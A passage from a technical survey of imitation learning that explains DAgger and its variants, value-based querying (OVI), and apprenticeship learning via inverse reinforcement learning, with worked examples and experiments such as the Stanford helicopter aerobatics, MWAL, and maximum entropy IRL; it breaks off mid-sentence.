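The expert's corrections may be poor. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly between trees with a single camera. Pilots avoid trees early, so ordinary demonstrations contained no hard turns at close range. During DAgger's later rounds, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it. Without feedback from their commands, pilots turned the stick too far, and the learner's performance could fall quickly once it copied these exaggerated turns. The team added a line on the screen to show where each command would lead. Pilots also reacted late to the drone's sudden turns, so the team let them label a replay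 at one-third speed.

The third problem was that an early policy would fly the drone into trees. The pilot could take over or force a landing, which protected the drone but left the dataset without labels for the most dangerous states. DAgger's guarantee then holds only if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region. The drone later avoided more than 680 trees over more than three kilometres.

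*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured how much label quality matters. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then 40 more by remote control and, separately, 40 sets of corrections on half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 sets of corrections. Five of the students then drove the robot and afterwards tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling program. Although they could do the task well, they could not reliably reproduce what they had done, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

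One response is to give the expert real control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that having the expert label actions without controlling the car makes driving less safe, and that the apparent lag in the steering spoils the labels. In their method the human takes over, so every label is an action the human carried out. It outperformed both DAgger and cloning in simulated and real driving. The drawback is that the human has to let the learner go wrong far enough to be instructive, then take over before it goes further.

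### When agreement is the wrong measure

DAgger also counts all disagreements with the expert equally, a weakness that perfect labels would not remove. For example, two learners might drive the 100-step road with the ditch. The first weaves the whole way, steering right whenever it is in the lane and left whenever it is on the verge. It disagrees with the expert on half its steps and collects a reward of 50. The second steers right twice at the start, slides into the ditch and then holds straight, as the expert would also do there. Because it disagrees on only two steps in 100, it is a much better imitator by DAgger's measure, even though it collects a reward of only 1.

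Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, raise the same worry using the example of a road beside a cliff. Their method, AggreVaTe, lets the learner act until a random moment, tries an action there, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode. It records the cost that follows and trains the policy to choose actions that lead to low costs. Turning towards the cliff therefore counts as a serious mistake. But somebody has to measure the cost, and each example requires the expert to finish the episode instead of giving a single answer.

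The expert's costs can also mislead a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a long, safe one. The short road has a low cost for an expert who can manage it, so AggreVaTe may train the learner to take that road even if no policy in Π can stay on it.

DAgger can also get stuck on the worse policy because of the data it collects. Laskey and colleagues construct a problem with three forks in a row, where the learner can only go always left or always right. Always going left is better, and the expert normally does so. But with a probability of up to a quarter, a run goes right at the first fork by chance, and the expert then chooses right at the other two. If the first demonstrations happen to go this way, most labels are "right", so the learner goes right. It then reaches only the right-hand forks and receives one "left" and two "right" labels on every later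 run, so it keeps going right. Cloning learns to go left as more demonstrations arrive, but DAgger never does. Such a start rapidly becomes less likely with more initial demonstrations.

### Whether the answers add anything

The most serious challenge comes from Foster and colleagues, who prove that no querying method can improve on cloning in general when the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. They show that DAgger's imitation gap after n labelled episodes is at most of order uT log|Π|/n. With a reward of up to 1 at every step and u = 1, this is T log|Π|/n, the same order as their bound for cloning.

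Experiments with artificial experts fit this. Laskey and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect expert. DAgger did better when the learner was a linear classifier too simple to represent the expert's policy. With deep decision trees that could represent it, the two methods learned at the same rate. Both of the 2011 games match the case where DAgger did better, since their learners were linear functions of what was on the screen.

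Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) improved a model on arithmetic and mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a student. The student was a fresh copy of the original model, so it could represent the expert. It matched the expert's accuracy by cloning its written solutions. Having the student write its own solutions for the expert to score was neither more accurate nor faster. When the solutions came from a source the student could not represent, such as a much larger model, cloning fell well short.

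Querying can still help a learner that can represent the expert if the expert is noisy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that at each step the expert slips with probability η and takes an action from some other distribution, while the learner tries to match the expert's performance without slips. With a slip rate of 5%, fewer than 1% of 100-step recordings contain no slip. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially in the horizon T, like (1−η)^(−T). A learner that queries needs a number of rounds that grows only with T², because a slip spoils one answer without throwing the run off course. These results assume that the learner knows the slip rate and the distribution of slips, though a further proof covers unknown noise when the ideal expert is deterministic. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics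 with noisy teachers, querying clearly beat cloning.

Asking the expert questions is not automatically worthwhile when the expert's policy is outside the learner's policy class. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner in this position cannot in general improve its guarantees, even with an oracle that returns the expert's value for any state and action. For the questions to help, something else in the problem has to be simple enough to learn.

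### Learning values instead of actions

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, propose that this can be the expert's value function, Q_E(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The definition of recoverability uses the same quantity, but in terms of cost instead of reward. Viano and colleagues assume only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that includes Q_E. The learner need not be able to represent the expert's policy.

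Values can be far simpler than policies because an expert's choices may follow patterns that make no difference to the reward. In one of their examples, the learner sees a string of n bits. The expert uses a complicated function of the string to choose between actions 0 and 1, but both lead to equally good states, and only a third action is bad. Two numbers are enough to describe a class containing the value function. For a policy class to cover every such expert, the base-2 logarithm of its size must be at least 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is over a million for n = 20.

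Their algorithm, OVI, starts from the same step-by-step sum as DAgger's bound:

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σₜ E_{s∼d_π at step t} Σₐ [ π_E(a|s) − π(a|s) ] Q_E(s, a)

DAgger's analysis replaces the differences in value with their maximum, u, while OVI keeps the values themselves. The learner sees no rewards, so it does not know Q_E, but it can look for a policy that is nearly as good as the expert under every candidate in 𝒬. Such a policy is also nearly as good under the true Q_E. For each time step t in turn, the algorithm does the following.

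1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step t.
2. Begin with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Find the candidate Q in 𝒬 under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the widest margin.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^{ηQ(s, a)}, where η is now a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions that this candidate rates highly become more likely.
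5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 K times, and use the average of the K policies at step t.

Like forward training, this keeps the states at step t fixed while the policy for that step changes.

To bring the imitation gap down to g, OVI needs a number of expert answers of order

T⁵R⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ) / g⁴

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions, R the largest total reward and δ the allowed chance of failure. The size of the policy class does not appear. As a practical estimate the bound is hopeless, since T⁵ alone is ten billion for T = 100. A variant reduces the number of answers to order T³R² log(|𝒬|/δ)/g², though not the number of practice runs. What the theorem establishes is that the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated without making the task harder, provided that its values are simple.

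For tasks of more than one step, the table shows when a learner can succeed with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the horizon and the logarithm of the class size.

| The learner can represent | Recordings only | Queries to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The true reward function | No | No |

For the middle row, Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with about X states and a class 𝒬 of just two functions. Any method that learns from recordings alone needs on the order of X/g trajectories in the worst case. Methods that derive their policy purely from value functions can do even worse. On a task with three states, their expected loss is at least 1/4, where the maximum reward is 1, however many recordings they have. In this task, two first actions have equal value, but the expert always takes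 the same one. A learner guided by values chooses between them at random, so it often reaches a state the expert never visited, and the recordings don't show what to do there. Asking the expert once in that state would provide the answer. Recordings can suffice if the expert's states cover those the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

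Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-jointed arm, and landing a spacecraft. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and SPOIL, a value-based method that uses only recordings, received 10 expert trajectories. DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of the expert's answers along their own trajectories. They repeated each run with 50 random seeds.

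With 64 units, cloning and DAgger worked well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI had the best results across the range of sizes and still performed well with two units per layer. On the cart and the two-jointed arm, both value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger. On the pendulum and the lander, the two querying methods did best, so querying the expert seems to have mattered more on those tasks than the values did.

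The evidence supports the theory only indirectly. The number of units stands in for what a network can represent, and nobody checked whether the small networks could represent Q_E. The tested version of OVI also used one policy for all time steps and mixed the expert's states into its data, and the theorem covers neither change. Finally, the expert was a network that answered consistently, unlike Laskey's students.

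In a separate artificial task, OVI approached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger, but its trajectories never resembled the expert's. Doing as well as the expert by acting differently is an advantage if 𝒬 contains the right value function, but a risk if it does not, because the learner may drop any of the expert's habits that make no difference under its candidate value functions.

The last row of the table concerns a learner that can represent the reward but not the expert's values, Q_E. Viano and colleagues prove that even if this learner knows the reward exactly and may query the expert, it needs on the order of X/g rounds for some two-step tasks with about X states. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Q_E contains that information because it includes the consequences of each action. Without Q_E, the learner must either ask the expert what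 to do in each state and copy the answer, or try the actions and see where they lead.

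## The case for inferring the goal and practising: apprenticeship learning

In apprenticeship learning, the learner tries actions and sees where they lead, usually in a simulator, guided by a reward it has inferred from the recordings.

Abbeel and Ng inferred a reward instead of copying actions because the field of reinforcement learning, they observe, treats the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task, ahead of policies and value functions. A policy for motorway driving, for example, must specify an action for every arrangement of the surrounding cars. The reward may need only a weight for collisions, one for each lane and a few others, and these weights can stay the same when the traffic changes.

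If the car ends up on the roadside verge, where no recording shows what the expert would do, the learner can use an inferred reward and an accurate simulator to choose an action. Suppose it has inferred that being in the lane is good and being in the ditch is bad. In the simulator, steering left from the verge leads back to the lane and steering right leads to the ditch, so a planning program can work out that the car should steer left. Viano and colleagues proved that knowing the reward is not enough when the learner does not know the consequences of its actions, but Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows them.

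### Rewards built from features

The method starts with k features of a state, which a person chooses. Each is a number between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or whether it has just hit another car. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R*(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s) = w* · φ(s)

The learner is given the features φ but not the weights w*. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1.

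The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of the features that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the value of a policy is V(π) = w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same k totals therefore have the same value, even if they behave very differently and regardless of how many states the world has. The learner estimates the expert's totals, μ_E, by averaging them over the recorded trajectories.

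Now suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. Then

|V(π_E) − V(π)| = |w* · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w* is at most the sum of its absolute weights, which is at most 1. The argument holds for any weights in the class, so the learner can match the expert's performance without identifying the true weights. The bound applies in both directions, so a policy that matches the expert's totals this closely cannot be much better than the expert either.

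### The max-margin algorithm

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and learning to do well under it.

1. Choose any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t:

   t = max over w of min over j of w · (μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾)

3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
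4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Compute the feature expectations of this policy, add it to the list and return to line 2.

Line 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Each policy corresponds to a point in k-dimensional space, and the program looks for the flat boundary that best separates the expert's point from all the learner's points. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, solves the same problem. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the inferred reward as a classifier that tells the expert apart from every strategy the learner has tried. The learner then looks for a strategy that the classifier would label as the expert's.

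When the algorithm stops, there is no reward in the class under which the expert beats every policy on the list by more than ε. So at least one policy on the list is good enough under the true reward, but which one depends on the unknown reward weights. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. A person can test the policies and pick an acceptable one, and a theorem of geometry ensures that they need to test at most k + 1. Alternatively, a program can find the weighted average of the learner's points that is closest to μ_E, and use the weights in that average as probabilities. Before each episode, it draws one policy at random and follows it to the end. The feature expectations of this mixture equal the weighted average, so the ε bound applies to it.

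### The projection method on a three-lane road

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no special optimisation software. It keeps a single running average, μ̄, instead of comparing the expert with every earlier policy. In each iteration, the weights are the difference between the expert's totals and this average, w = μ_E − μ̄. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, with feature expectations μ. The program then moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ and stops at the point closest to μ_E, which is a fraction α of the way:

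α = (μ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

An empty three-lane road with two features can illustrate the method. The first feature is 1 when the car is in the left lane, the second is 1 when it is in the right lane, and both are 0 in the middle lane. Multiplying the feature expectations by (1 − γ) turns them into shares of the driving time, with early steps counting for more. The expert spends 20% of the time in the left lane, 60% in the right and 20% in the middle, so μ_E = (0.2, 0.6). The learner can start in any lane, and its first policy is to stay in the middle, which gives μ̄ = (0, 0) and a distance of 0.632 from the expert.

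| Iteration | Weights (left, right) | Best policy | New average μ̄ | Distance to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | Always right | (0, 0.6) | 0.200 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | Always left | (0.147, 0.512) | 0.103 |
| 3 | (0.053, 0.088) | Always right | (0.127, 0.578) | 0.076 |

In iteration 2, the weights do not reward being in the right lane, where the expert spends most of the time. They reward only the features on which the average so far still falls short of the expert, so they don't show what the expert prefers. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward.

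On this road, the max-margin algorithm would stop after two iterations, because by then its list contains the policies for all three lanes, and a mixture of 20% left, 60% right and 20% middle matches the expert exactly. At that point the projection method still gives the middle lane a weight of 34%, and can reduce it only gradually by adding more of the other policies.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm, which dates from 1956. The achievable feature expectations form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the learner seeks the point of the solid closest to the expert's feature expectations. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, the number of deterministic policies has 9,865 digits, so no program can list them.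 The reinforcement learning step finds the corner furthest in the direction w without listing them all. Zahavy and colleagues could therefore use a known improvement to the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, called away steps, which reduce the weight on policies that turned out to be unhelpful, such as the middle-lane policy here. With away steps, the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Other researchers later changed how the learner chooses the reward by treating the matching problem as a game.

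Each drive in the mixture stays in one lane from start to finish, although the expert changed lanes, and only the average over many drives resembles the expert. Zahavy and colleagues cite a method for turning any mixture into a single policy that chooses its actions at random in each state and has the same feature expectations. But neither the mixture nor that policy reflects why the expert changed lanes. If the expert moved left to overtake, the two lane features do not record that reason, and a policy that matches them perfectly could still crash on a busy road.

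### What "near-optimal" means

The proof compares the learner only with the expert, not with the best possible policy, so the learner is near-optimal in the ordinary sense only if the expert is. If the expert collects 60 when 100 is possible, the learner is guaranteed 60 − ε. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Abbeel and Ng's next paper, uses the term in a relative sense, for performance that is near-optimal "compared to the teacher".

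The learner can still do better than the expert. The max-margin algorithm guarantees that some policy on its list does at most ε worse than the expert under the true reward, and it doesn't limit how much better that policy can be. But nobody can be sure which policy that is without knowing the true reward.

The guarantee also covers only rewards that the features can express. If even the closest weighted sum of features differs slightly from the true reward at each step, Abbeel and Ng show that the possible loss grows in proportion to that error. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100, and an error of up to 0.01 per step can add as much as 2 to the imitation gap. The weakness is serious when a feature is missing altogether, as overtaking was on the three-lane road.

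### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems. The first limits the number of iterations for both versions of the algorithm to the order of

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) )

The proof rests on the progress made in one iteration. The new policy is the best one for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so under those weights it does at least as well as the expert. Its point therefore lies at least as far as the expert's in the direction from μ̄ towards μ_E, and the line from μ̄ to the new point must pass closer to the expert than μ̄ does. As long as the distance is above ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most

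√( k / (k + (1−γ)²ε²) )

For 64 features and ε(1−γ) = 0.1, which is a loss of 10% of the largest possible total reward, this factor is 0.99992. Closing the gap from the greatest possible starting distance would take about 56,000 iterations, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations in the driving experiment described below.

The second theorem concerns demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value is at most ε below the expert's if the number of recorded trajectories, m, satisfies

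m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With k = 64, ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 12,800 and the logarithm is 7.85, so the learner needs about 100,000 trajectories. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. A world with more states would need no more trajectories, provided the same 64 features still described the reward.

The figure is so large because the proof covers the worst case. It requires each of the 64 averages to be accurate to within 0.00625 of its full range, so that the combined length of the errors stays within half of ε even if they all point the same way. A real reward usually gives weight to only some of the features, and errors in the others don't affect the value.

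Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. If the cloned policy is a table with a separate choice of four actions in each of 16,384 cells, the bound is about 1.8 million trajectories for the same 10% loss. Both methods' figures are upper limits, so either method may need fewer. Making the grid finer increases the figure for the table but doesn't change the figure for the 64 features.

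The advantage comes from the person who chose the features. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could express any reward. On the same grid, that would mean 65,536 features, and the theorem would require about 190 million trajectories.

### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used this grid. An agent tries to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the action fails and it moves at random. The grid is divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, and each feature records whether the agent is in a particular region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so on average about six did. The expert followed the optimal policy.

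They compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the expert. The first, "mimic the expert", copies the expert's action wherever it has seen the expert act, and acts at random elsewhere. The other two learn one rule for each region. One always takes the expert's most common action in that region, and the other chooses actions at random, with the same frequencies as the expert.

Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed, in a comparison that ran from one trajectory to 100,000. It needed fewer still when the experimenters revealed which regions carried rewards, but not how large those rewards were. The regional rules did better than "mimic the expert" at first, because a single observation sets their action in 256 cells. But they never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region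 cannot represent the expert's policy. In the terms of cloning theory, the expert's policy was not realizable with these rules, whereas the true reward was, being exactly a weighted sum of the features.

The comparison favoured apprenticeship learning in two other ways. The reinforcement learning step used a planning program that had the exact transition probabilities, so the learner did not have to infer them from the demonstrations. The reported score is also that of the best policy on the list, which the experimenters could identify because they knew the hidden reward. The result is good evidence that a simple reward can take less data to learn than a complicated policy, but the experiment did not test what happens when the features or the simulator are wrong.

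### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. It travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded its position across the road and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 iterations, a person inspected the policies and chose one.

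The table gives percentages of time, with the human driver's first and the learner's second. It also gives the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

| Style | In collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 | −0.077 |
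| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | +0.009 |

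Abbeel and Ng report that the learner reproduced every style. In the two middle rows of driving styles, the same two positions on the road serve opposite purposes. A learner that matched only the lanes could not distinguish swerving to avoid a car from swerving to hit one, but the collision feature separates them. The nasty learner hit slightly more cars than its teacher and divided its time between the lanes quite differently.

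The weights mostly make intuitive sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. The driver in the last row neither sought nor avoided collisions, and the weight on collisions is close to zero. Weights on things the driver never did are less reliable. These styles had no true reward, so the experiment could not measure the imitation gap, and the final step relied on a person's judgement. Still, the learner had only one recording of each style, whereas the theorem would require about 19,000 with 15 features and the same accuracy as before.

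The nasty style also shows concretely what "near-optimal" means. The learner became good at crashing because its teacher was.

### Taking a reward to a new place

The claim that rewards transfer needs a different test, in which the learner takes weights inferred in one place and uses them in another. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrations with a robotic car to infer how a driver trades off factors such as the sharpness of turns, the smoothness of the path and the distance to obstacles. A person drove in one car park, and the program then planned routes through another. It learned a tidy style, a sloppy one and one that put little penalty on reversing.

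Abbeel and Ng also worked with Kolter on a four-legged robot whose reward had 25 features. A teacher marked the best path for the body across a fairly simple board and the best foothold near each of about 20 steps. The robot then planned its own way across different terrain from a height map. A recording of leg movements would have helped little there, because the holes and bumps were in other places. In both cases, the planner had a map of the new place and relied on it as much as on the inferred weights.

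### Learning to fly a helicopter

The best-known physical demonstration of apprenticeship learning is a series of flights by radio-controlled helicopters at Stanford University. A helicopter is hard to control and model, and a mistake can destroy it. Unlike in the grid world, no accurate simulator was available, so the algorithm had to learn the helicopter's dynamics as well as the expert's goal.

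The usual way to learn unknown dynamics was to explore, deliberately steering the machine into situations that the model predicted badly. The helicopter team had its first crash this way, when a human pilot moved the sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng proposed a method that takes the reward as given and starts from a teacher's flights instead of exploring. A program fits a model to the recorded data, finds the best policy according to the model and tries it on the real machine. If the policy performs worse than the teacher, the program adds the data from that attempt and repeats the process.

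They proved that the loop ends with a policy about as good as the teacher's within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the problem. With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for the teacher's own policy. The best policy in the model must do at least as well there as the teacher's, so if it does worse in reality, the model was wrong about it. The failed attempt must then have reached states and actions where the model was inaccurate, and the data from those visits help correct it. This can happen only a limited number of times. The learner visits unfamiliar states only while trying to fly well, which is gentler than deliberate exploration, though the proof does not rule out a crash.

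In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used this approach for four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed: a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies steeply tilted circles with its tail or its nose towards the centre. For the flips and rolls, five minutes of upright flight by the pilot gave a good enough model. The funnels took two rounds of improvement. In one test, the helicopter flew 12 circuits of a funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep up that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

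The reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position and speed and sudden changes in the controls. The team first used the 2004 algorithm to set the weights, but many of the intermediate rewards it produced were unsafe to fly. The three-lane road example suggests that this happened because an intermediate reward corrects whatever the earlier policies lacked and may ignore everything else, which is harmless in theory but dangerous in flight. The team therefore compared each flight with the pilot's and adjusted by hand the weights of the features that differed most. For example, the first flips oscillated and the pilot's did not, so the team raised the penalty for changing the controls. This followed the idea of the 2004 algorithm, but people inferred the weights themselves.

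#### From a pilot's attempts to an airshow

Even with good weights, somebody had to specify the path of each manoeuvre. The team's hand-written paths failed repeatedly for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng solved this by inferring the path the pilot was trying to fly.

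Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) describe the full system in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. The pilot flies a manoeuvre about ten times, and the team keeps roughly the five best attempts. The program treats each attempt as a noisy version of one hidden, intended trajectory. It alternates between lining up the attempts in time and estimating the trajectory that best fits them while obeying the helicopter's dynamics. A plain average would not work, because the pilot flies at a slightly different pace each time and the average might be physically impossible. Because the pilot's errors differ between attempts, the inferred trajectory can be better than any single attempt. The team also added the kind of advice a human beginner gets, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

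The aligned attempts also improved the model. In violent manoeuvres, a general model fitted to 20 minutes of flight data could be wrong about vertical acceleration by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity, partly because it left out the air the rotor had set moving. The program therefore fitted a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre, giving most weight to data from within a second or two of it.

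The table shows where the three parts of each system came from.

| | Flips, rolls and funnels, 2006 | Airshows, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 24 features, with weights that people adjusted after comparing flights with the pilot's | A penalty for leaving the path inferred from the pilot's attempts |
| Dynamics | One model fitted to the pilot's flight data and, for the funnels, to test flights | A general model plus a local one for each moment, later refined with autonomous flights |
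| Controller | An optimal-control program, run before the flight | The same kind of program, run again 20 times a second in flight |

Both systems used optimal control to compute the controller, rather than copying the pilot's stick movements. The program approximates the dynamics near a path with linear equations, computes the exact best response for those equations, and then repeats both steps around the improved path.

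With the 2010 system, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt, and flew whole airshows of loops, rolls, flips and other manoeuvres without a pause. In its first run of one airshow, the typical position error was 3.29 metres. Adding data from its own flights to the model reduced this to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. It also landed 25 times with its engine off, without damage, which no autonomous helicopter had done before.

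These flights are strong evidence for inferring a goal and planning towards it, but weaker evidence for the 2004 algorithm. The 2010 reward penalises distance from a path, much like the reward in the 1997 robot-arm experiment, an approach Abbeel and Ng had considered unsuitable for motorway driving. It suits aerobatics because the task is to fly a particular path. The team chose the size of the penalties by hand and found that a fairly wide range worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred path.

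The engineers also supplied knowledge for the manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips in place while spinning at about 320 degrees a second. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The engineers rewrote the dynamics so that the controller could ignore the spin, then added the spin as a fixed command.

The helicopter could also recover from positions well away from the pilot's path. In flight, the controller repeatedly planned the next two seconds from the helicopter's current position, which in simulation usually brought it about 80% of the way back to the path. On a calm day, Abbeel and colleagues could switch off this replanning and still complete an airshow, though less accurately. In winds of about 20 miles an hour, some manoeuvres were possible only with replanning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off the path that it had to turn inward by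 90 degrees to return. The controller worked out that turn in flight, using the model and the penalty for being off the path.

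## Later methods: matching behaviour as a game

The helicopter team eventually adjusted its reward weights by hand. Later methods keep Abbeel and Ng's aim of doing about as well as the expert under an unknown reward, but they choose the reward differently. Most amount to a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other looks for a reward under which that policy does worse than the expert.

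### A learner that can beat its teacher

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, started from a drawback of matching feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature. A learner that matches a bad driver's totals drives almost as badly. Their remedy uses something engineers often know, which is whether more of a feature is good or bad. The engineer defines every feature so that more is better, for example "not in a collision" instead of "in a collision". The unknown weights w are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1. The learner looks for the mixture of policies ψ that achieves

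v* = max over ψ of min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E)

The opponent puts the weight on the features where the learner compares worst with the expert, and the learner picks the mixture of policies that makes this worst comparison as favourable as possible. The game's value, v*, is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it stays the same if the opponent has to choose its weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

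The value can also be positive. Suppose a car has one feature for speed and one for safety, and the expert averages 0.5 and 0.6. One policy averages 0.9 and 0.5, and another averages 0.4 and 1.0. Neither beats the expert on both features. But a learner that chooses between them by coin toss before each drive averages 0.65 and 0.75. It beats the expert by 0.15 on each feature, and therefore by 0.15 under any permitted weights. A learner that only matched the expert's averages would miss this gain.

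Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, starts by weighting all features equally. In each round, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then cuts every feature's weight, most heavily where that policy does best relative to the expert, so features on which the learner lags gain influence. The final mixture gives each round's policy the same probability. With 64 features, the proof requires about 17,000 rounds to guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the largest possible total, compared with about 56,000 for the projection method. With 6,400 features, the figures are about 35,000 and 8.6 million, because MWAL's figure grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

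Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast without caring about collisions and had 1.1 per second. The projection method reproduced that rate exactly, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, but MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. MWAL produced the same figures with no expert at all, by setting μ_E to zero, so its good driving in that case came from the engineer's knowledge of the features, not from the demonstrations. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. The game's value is then zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

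Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for a learner that does not know the dynamics. The learner estimates the results of actions that the expert took often and assumes that every other action leads to a "dead state". On the road, steering right from the lane would count as leading to the dead state. This assumption keeps the learner off the verge but gives it no way back if it ends up there. The number of recordings required also grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states.

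### Maximum entropy: one reward for an imperfect expert

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching leaves too much open. Every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, and many different mixtures of policies have the same totals. They resolve the ambiguity by choosing a probability distribution over whole paths. Of all the distributions whose average feature counts match the expert's, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. If each action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

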